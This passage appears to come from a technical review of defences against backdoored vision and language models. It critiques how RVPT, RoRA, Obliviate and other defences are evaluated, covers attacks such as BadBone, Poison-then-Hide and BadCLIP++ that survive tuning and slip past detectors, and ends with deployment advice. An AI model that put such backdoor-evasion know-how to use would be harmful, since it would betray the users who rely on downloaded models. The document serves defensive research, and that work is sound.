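Flip-ASR has weaknesses too. A model that labels every image "no tumour" has a Flip-ASR of zero because no label can flip, but it misses every tumour. In the example above, the highest possible Flip-ASR is 90%, since the model already gets 40 of the 400 tumours wrong. A tester should therefore also report clean accuracy for each class. Some images also lie so close to a boundary that any patch would flip their labels, even without a backdoor, which is another reason to run the same trigger through a clean encoder.

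### Whose transfer the test measures

The language-model experiments also use more than one dataset, which can look like a test of transfer. Luong and Chen planted backdoors using one dataset and tuned RoRA, their LoRA-based defence, on another. When the user's task was SST-2, a set of film reviews, the attacker used IMDB, another set of film reviews. The attacker used the film-review set MR when the task was product reviews (CR), and SST-2 when it was grammatical judgements (CoLA).

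This shows that the backdoor still works when the data changes from the attacker's to the user's. Luong and Chen tested each tuned model only on the task it was tuned for, so their results don't show whether the defence also works when the data changes.

| Experiment | Attacker's data | Defender's tuning data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoRA on film reviews | IMDB | SST-2 | SST-2 |
| RoRA on grammar | SST-2 | CoLA | CoLA |
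| RVPT, main test | CC3M | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| RVPT, transfer test | CC3M | ImageNet | OxfordPets |

The second and third datasets differ only in the last row. A similar test for RoRA would tune it on film reviews and measure ASR on product reviews. Both tasks have the same two labels, so the tester could use the model as it is. Testing on grammar instead would require a new output layer. The tester could train that layer on clean CoLA sentences while keeping the LoRA update frozen, which would show whether the model's internal features are still protected.

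Nobody has run the second test on RoRA, and there is reason to doubt that it would pass. The threshold that Luong and Chen derived applies only if the update still pushes the model towards the true label when the trigger is present. An update trained to classify sentiment may not do that when the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and then no scaling factor would guarantee success.

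### A fuller protocol

An attack can also fail to transfer to a new dataset, so low ASR there is evidence for a defence only if the attack works without it. Jin and colleagues trained models on photographs of house numbers, where their backdoor had a Flip-ASR of 45.22% with no defence applied. On handwritten digits, the same undefended models had a Flip-ASR of 1.07%, although they still classified 89% of the clean digits correctly. Testing a defence only on the handwritten digits could therefore have made it look effective even if it did nothing.

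Poor image quality can have the same effect. When Jin and colleagues added heavy noise to aerial photographs, both the trigger and the picture became hard to read. The undefended attack's success rate fell from 93.88% to 4.00%, and clean accuracy fell from 89.50% to 50.80%.

Four measurements on dataset B would separate these possibilities:

| Encoder | Added parameters | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
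| Clean | None | How often the trigger pattern causes the target label by itself |
| Clean | Tuned on A | How much accuracy the tuning costs when there is no backdoor |
| Backdoored | None | Whether the attack works on B |
| Backdoored | Tuned on A | Whether the defence works on B |

If the target rates in the first, third and fourth rows were 0.5%, 90% and 3%, the defence would have removed about 97% of the trigger's effect, and the 2.5-point gap between the first and fourth rows would still need explaining. The second row matters most for RVPT because its main drawback on new data is lower accuracy. A defender who can't tell whether a downloaded model is infected has to accept that loss even if the model is clean.

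The test datasets should include some that are far from the tuning data, such as satellite images, textures or medical scans. Each needs several target classes, because one target can be much easier to protect than another. At least one target class should be missing from A, which may determine the result for CBPT. BadCLIP should be among the attacks. *GARD*, the newer defence that brought BadCLIP's attack success rate below 1%, doesn't test this in its main results, which use ImageNet for both the repair and the test.

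The tester should also repeat the whole procedure with different random samples and starting values. In a conference checklist, Zhang and colleagues said they had reported error bars or other information about statistical significance, on the grounds that they had run experiments with several choices of settings. Those experiments show how sensitive RVPT is to its settings, but not how much its results vary when the settings stay the same. Their transfer results have no error bars, so small differences mean little. For example, RVPT did slightly better against Blended on the pets when tuned on ImageNet (0.53%) than when tuned on the pets themselves (0.64%), a difference of roughly four images in a test of about 3,600.

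Larger differences can also come from chance. When Jin and colleagues ran their attack on a CLIP encoder with five random seeds and tested it on aerial photographs, the mean ASR was 61.04%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±19.57 points. Defences may vary less, but only repeated runs can show that. Five runs of RVPT on ImageNet would take slightly less time than a single run of CleanCLIP.

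## Testing against attacks built for tuning, and for backdoors that return

Most tests so far used attacks designed without considering the defence, on models where the backdoor already worked. Newer attacks target the tuning step. Some backdoors stay inactive until the user tunes the model, and others survive far more training on clean data than a defender with few samples could do.

### Backdoors that appear only after tuning

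*BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) poisons image classifiers so that the backdoor acts only when the image carries the trigger and the user has learned a prompt for a particular task. Users therefore cannot rely on testing a downloaded model before tuning it. The prompt here is a trainable frame, 30 pixels wide, around the image, and the models are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 98.66% for a poisoned ResNet-50, compared with 12.44% for a clean ResNet-50 with its own prompt. On the smaller ResNet-18, ASR was 97.28% when the user learned a patch at a fixed position instead of a frame.

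Without a prompt, the trigger sent only 0.10% of ImageNet images to the target output, the same as in a clean model. Yang and colleagues also report a 24.16% error rate on triggered ImageNet images for both the clean and the poisoned ResNet-50. But the poisoned model gets about 28% of ordinary ImageNet images wrong, and adding the trigger, a white square, should not make it more accurate. The poisoned model's figures may have been copied from the clean model's, which would weaken the evidence that the backdoor is inactive without a prompt.

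The attacker also has to know the user's task, and the user has to follow the provider's rule for which ImageNet outputs stand for which of the task's classes. CLIP needs no such rule, because its captions name the classes. Yang and colleagues leave CLIP to future work, so their results don't show how well the attack would work against prompts inside a vision transformer.

Retraining every weight on clean data is not a dependable last resort against Poison-then-Hide, an attack by Jin and colleagues. On aerial photographs in 45 classes, the ASR of a ResNet-50 rose from 0.01% as released to 87.05% after the user retrained the whole model on clean images. For a CLIP image encoder, ASR rose from 6.11% to 60.41%. The low starting figures are weak evidence that the backdoor was hidden, because the released ResNet-50 classified only 2% of the aerial photographs correctly, about the same as guessing.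 Better evidence is that two detectors, described below, found nothing in the released models.

The older Latent attack relies on layers that the user leaves frozen, so freezing the base model gives it the condition it needs. Jin and colleagues report that its attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99% to 0% when the user tuned all the layers. Poison-then-Hide works whether or not the base is frozen. In one LoRA run on photographs of house numbers, its ASR was 54.98%, about the same as with full tuning (54.10%). Roughly 10 points of each figure come from digits that already belong to the target class. Jin and colleagues did not test prompt tuning.

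Clean data removed this backdoor in one special case, when the user's tuning set included trigger-free, correctly labelled copies of all the images the attacker had poisoned. ASR then fell to zero. With three-quarters of the copies it averaged 7%, and with a quarter or a half it varied greatly from run to run. The copies probably helped because the trigger is faint, so a poisoned image and its clean copy are nearly identical but have conflicting labels. A defender has no way of knowing which images to collect.

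Inactive backdoors also complicate the comparison of clean and backdoored encoders with and without the defence. A low ASR in the untuned backdoored encoder normally means that the attack doesn't work on the test dataset, but here it may only mean that nobody has tuned the model yet. Testers should therefore also measure ASR in a backdoored encoder with ordinary tuning, and credit the defence only if ASR is high there and low with the defence in place.

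### A backdoor that survives clean tuning

BadCLIP++, the successor to BadCLIP, violates the assumption that enough clean training will gradually weaken a backdoor. The table shows the ASR (%) that *BadCLIP++* reports for the two attacks on a ResNet-50 CLIP.

| Defence | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.81 | 99.99 |
| Full tuning on clean pairs | 92.50 | 99.99 |
| CleanCLIP | 89.60 | 99.98 |
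| CleanerCLIP, a later variant | 1.61 | 96.32 |
| Linear probe | 76.00 | 87.43 |

CleanerCLIP nearly removes BadCLIP but has little effect on its successor. Of these defences, only the linear probe freezes the encoder, and its results show that the trigger still changes the image embedding enough to mislead a new classifier.

The paper also offers a theoretical reason for the persistence. Let L_bd be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the attack works, and g_bd its gradient. Let g_ft be the gradient of the clean training loss, η the size of a training step and κ a limit on how sharply L_bd curves. One step of clean training then changes the backdoor's loss by

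ΔL_bd ≤ −η (g_bd · g_ft) + ½ κ η² ‖g_ft‖².

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the first term is negative, and the whole right-hand side is also negative when η is below 2(g_bd · g_ft)/(κ‖g_ft‖²). A step of clean training then leaves the backdoor at least as strong by this measure. However, the paper proves only that g_bd · g_ft is not negative. If it is zero, the right-hand side is positive, and the backdoor could weaken without violating the bound.

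The argument also covers only one small step on CLIP's own weights with its own training loss. RVPT trains different parameters and adds a penalty that pushes features away from those of the infected encoder, so the argument gives no reason to expect RVPT to fail.

In the paper's plots, images with the BadCLIP++ trigger form a tighter cluster than images with BadCLIP's, and the cluster lies closer to images of real bananas. That leaves CBPT less room to move the "banana" caption away from triggered images without also moving it away from real ones. RVPT could also struggle, since its classification loss protects features needed to recognize real bananas. These predictions would be straightforward to test, because CBPT's main results already use a ResNet-50 CLIP and the BadCLIP++ attack also works on ViT-B/32, RVPT's usual encoder.

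### Which defences have faced these attacks

None of the three papers tested RVPT, CBPT, Obliviate or RoRA.

| Attack | Defences tried | Most effective against the attack |
|---|---|---|
| BadBone | Neural Cleanse, ABS, MNTD, NAD, CLP, D-BR | CLP, at a cost in accuracy |
| Poison-then-Hide | Neural Cleanse, DECREE, Fine-Pruning, MIMIC, DeDe, MARTINI, CLIP-Inspector | CLIP-Inspector, which left ASR at 2.15% |
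| BadCLIP++ | Nineteen, including CleanCLIP, CleanerCLIP, DECREE and SafeCLIP | SafeCLIP, which left ASR at 0.37% but clean accuracy at 15.21% |

Yang and colleagues seem too harsh in counting CLP as a failure. CLP stopped the attack on a ResNet-18 but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.52% to 52.10%. A clean ResNet-18 with a prompt reaches only 54.10%. The poisoned model started higher because the attacker's extra training had also taught it the task, so most of the accuracy lost to CLP had come from that training.

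The abstract of *BadCLIP++* reports an ASR above 99.90% under all nineteen defences, but the paper's results for CleanerCLIP and SafeCLIP contradict this. SafeCLIP, however, would not help someone who downloads an infected model, because it is a method for training safely on data that may be poisoned.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Kim and colleagues tested Obliviate against an attacker who knows how it works. Obliviate enlarges the added weights and discourages the model from concentrating its attention on a few words. The attacker therefore modified POR, an attack that forces a preset output vector, to strengthen the base model's weights and reduce the attention the trigger receives. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, for RoBERTa on film reviews (SST-2).

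| Tuning | Original POR, plain / Obliviate | Adapted POR, plain / Obliviate |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 100 / 5.18 | 97.45 / 5.45 |
| LoRA | 100 / 9.04 | 66.33 / 10.62 |
| Prefix | 100 / 4.64 | 100 / 4.78 |

Obliviate withstood this attacker, but the attacker was not very strong. With LoRA, the attacker's changes reduced the attack's success on an undefended model by a third and raised it against Obliviate by only 1.58 points. The changes helped more when the attacker could choose the best trigger and target label, raising success against Obliviate from 9.07% to 16.08%.

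A more demanding test would let the attacker optimise against a model defended with Obliviate and keep only attacks that still work at full strength under plain LoRA. This threat is realistic because BadBone and Poison-then-Hide are already designed to account for the user's ordinary tuning in a similar way. POR was also a fairly easy attack to start with, since Obliviate is weaker against sentence-structure triggers even when the attacker hasn't adapted to it.

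RVPT's main experiments include no attacker of this kind. All six of its attacks predate the method.

### What remains in the repaired model

The frozen base still contains the backdoor, so what needs testing is whether the trigger still affects the base and the added parameters together.

Poisoned accuracy is more informative here than ASR. Zhang and colleagues measured it on ImageNet, in per cent.

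| Model | BadNet | Blended | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CLIP | 58.29 | 54.16 | 55.34 |
| Backdoored, no defence | 10.36 | 1.05 | 0.18 |
| CleanCLIP | 39.66 | 46.12 | 4.25 |
| RVPT | 58.94 | 53.27 | 53.90 |

RVPT comes within 1.5 points of the clean model on all three attacks. For BadCLIP, adding the trigger lowers RVPT's accuracy by 7.9 points, from 61.81% to 53.90%. But the same trigger lowers a clean CLIP's accuracy by 6.7 points because it disturbs the image, so only about 1.2 points of the loss are specific to the repaired model. The comparison slightly favours RVPT because it learned from labelled ImageNet images and the clean CLIP did not.

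The attention maps suggest that the encoder still detects the trigger after RVPT. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the last layer of the backdoored encoder concentrates on the trigger, while the last layer of the RVPT-tuned encoder attends mainly to the bird in the photograph but still gives the trigger some attention. In two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, triggered images no longer form their own cluster after RVPT. This is what we would expect from successful suppression, but the plots and a single example image can't rule out a weaker trigger effect elsewhere.

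For language models, Kim and colleagues measured how closely the output for triggered text resembled the attacker's chosen vector. In RoBERTa with plain adapters, the resemblance was strong, especially in the upper layers. With Obliviate, it fell to the level of a clean model in every layer. However, the trigger could still move the output in some other direction. Comparing the output for each text with and without the trigger would test for this, and the same comparison on a clean model would show how much change to expect from an odd word like "cf".

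### Trying to bring the backdoor back

A backdoor can return after a little more training even when ASR is near zero. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, showed this for the opposite arrangement, with the backdoor in a LoRA adapter and a clean base model. The adapter made Qwen2.5-0.5B insert a malicious command into its answers. Removing one direction from each of the adapter's matrices reduced ASR from 60.4% to zero. Fu and Gao then merged the repaired adapter into the base, attached a new LoRA and trained it on five poisoned examples.

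| Starting point | ASR after 1 epoch | ASR after 2 epochs | Loss in first epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Infected adapter, one direction removed | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Infected adapter, repaired with LoRA-Patch | 100% | 100% | 0.235 |
| Infected adapter, output matrix set to zero | 0% | 100% | 2.266 |
| Clean adapter trained on 1,000 instructions | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |

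The clean base model is essential to this test. Five examples were enough to plant the backdoor in it within two epochs, so a repaired model that reaches 100% after two epochs may contain nothing of the old attack. The difference shows up only after the first epoch. If ASR(k) is the attack success rate after k epochs, the useful quantity is

R(k) = ASR_repaired(k) − ASR_clean(k).

For the adapter with one direction removed, R(1) is 100 points and R(2) is zero. A tester who measured only after the second epoch would therefore miss the surviving backdoor. Without a clean control, a tester would conclude that every model had a surviving backdoor.

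Fu and Gao also propose a stronger repair, which removes more directions and replaces them with parts of a clean adapter. With this repair, ASR was zero after one epoch and 25% after two, but the test used only 12 prompts, so a single prompt could change ASR by more than 8 percentage points. On 50 prompts and three random seeds, ASR after two epochs was 43%, about the same as with an ordinary clean adapter (42%).

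In a control experiment, they rotated the clean adapter's output directions at random, keeping its size and all its singular values the same. The adapter no longer resisted retraining, and ASR after two epochs rose from 41.7% to 100%. In this setting, a large update protected the model only if it pointed in useful directions. Obliviate, a defence that enlarges the added weights, might therefore resist retraining only to the extent that the task has given those weights a useful direction, but nobody has tested this.

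Someone repairing a frozen base could run a similar test by tuning RVPT prompts on an infected CLIP and on a clean one, then training both sets of prompts further on a few triggered images. Ordinary further tuning is worth testing separately because it needs no attacker. A user might adapt the repaired prompts to a new task with the classification loss alone, so training would no longer push the features away from those of the infected encoder.

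Jin and colleagues found that training on clean data alone can bring a backdoor back. Fine-Pruning, which removes inactive parts of the network, reduced the attack success rate of Poison-then-Hide to 20% in an already tuned ResNet-50 but lowered accuracy from 93% to 62%. More clean training restored the accuracy but raised the attack success rate to 48%. MIMIC, which trains a new encoder with a clean one as a reference, brought the rate below 4%. After further clean tuning, the rate rose to between 7% and 47%, depending on the quality of the reference and on whether the user had already tuned the infected model.

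### Checks that don't need the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure ASR and has to rely on indirect checks. These checks should cover the tuned model as well as the downloaded one, because the BadBone and Poison-then-Hide attacks may show no signs before tuning.

The check that needs the least compute is to add noise, blur or small random patches to clean images and measure how much the features and predictions change. Zhang and colleagues' perturbation resistivity measures this change for features. Counting the labels given to the altered images also helps, because it is suspicious if the model assigns many of them to a single class. But random patches are unlikely to resemble an optimised trigger, and no known threshold separates safe models from infected ones. The check is most useful for comparing a suspect model with a trusted one of the same design.

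Unusually high accuracy can be another clue. With a learned prompt, the BadBone ResNet-50 classified 91.04% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 51.58% for the official model. However, when the attacker used a different set of similar photographs, a poisoned ResNet-18 scored 54.16%, almost the same as the clean one, and the attack success rate was still 97.64%.

Some detectors use trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a pattern for each class and flags the model if one class needs an unusually small pattern. DECREE looks for a small pattern that gives all images similar embeddings. Both can fail badly on the newer attacks:

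- Neural Cleanse passed all six BadBone models, even though Yang and colleagues ran it with the prompts in place.
- On Poison-then-Hide, it flagged one of five tuned models, and the true target was not among its five most suspicious classes. DECREE flagged none.
- DECREE flagged 10% of BadCLIP++ models. Two other detectors, MM-BD and SEER, flagged 30% and 20%, but they also flagged 10% of clean models.

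The Poison-then-Hide trigger is a faint change across the whole image, which is probably why searches for a small pattern miss it. Inversion is therefore better at confirming a backdoor than at ruling one out, because it may find nothing when the search is set up for the wrong kind of pattern.

CLIP-Inspector had the best result. It reconstructs triggers using images from outside the task's data and can use them to repair the model. Jin and colleagues adapted it to fully tuned CLIP models, and it flagged all five that carried Poison-then-Hide. After repair, ASR was 2.15% and clean accuracy was 95.07%. Their ASR also counts correctly recognised images of the target class. These make up about one image in 45, or 2.2%, so the repair left almost no sign of the attack.

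This is still a small test of one attack. CLIP-Inspector works only with CLIP, and its makers designed it for learned prompts, so Jin and colleagues had to modify it. A defender would also need to know how often the modified version flags clean models. Nobody has tested it on an infected CLIP with RVPT's prompts in place. If it found no trigger there, RVPT could have suppressed the backdoor, or the prompts could have made the trigger harder to find.

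A filter that inspects each input can appear more effective than it is. On CLIP models backdoored with Poison-then-Hide, DeDe reduced the attack success rate to 6.97%, but only by rejecting 89% of clean images. The attack still worked on 66% of the triggered images that DeDe let through. Anyone who uses such a filter should measure how many clean inputs it rejects.

### Rules for deployment

A defender who decides to keep a suspect base can reduce the risk in several ways:

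- Store and version the base and the added parameters as one model, and make the software refuse to start if the added parameters are missing.
- Don't let other programs read the base's embeddings. Image search, captioning and duplicate detection each need protection of their own.
- Repeat the checks after every change, including more tuning, merging and compression. In Fu and Gao's tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, one backdoor responded to 34.2% of prompts with varied suffixes at 4-bit precision and 6.7% at 16-bit.
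- Keep the defence's extra loss when tuning for a new task, and tune from the original base with new added parameters instead of continuing from the old ones.
- Limit what a wrong answer can do. A person should review decisions that an attacker would profit from changing.

The best time to discard the base is before any of this work. If the original publisher still offers the model, downloading it from there and checking the file against its published hash is easier and safer than repairing a copy from an unknown source. This applies to OpenAI's CLIP and the official versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

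A defender should also discard the base if inversion finds a pattern that still controls the tuned model, or if other systems must use the base without the added parameters. They should also discard it if the provider can't explain where the weights came from but prescribes exactly how to tune them, since BadBone depends on the user following the provider's label rule. In medical or security work, unknown origin alone should be enough reason to discard the base, because no available check can show that a model is clean. Repair makes most sense when the base has been trained for a specialised field, no trustworthy equivalent exists, and an occasional attacker-chosen answer would do little harm.
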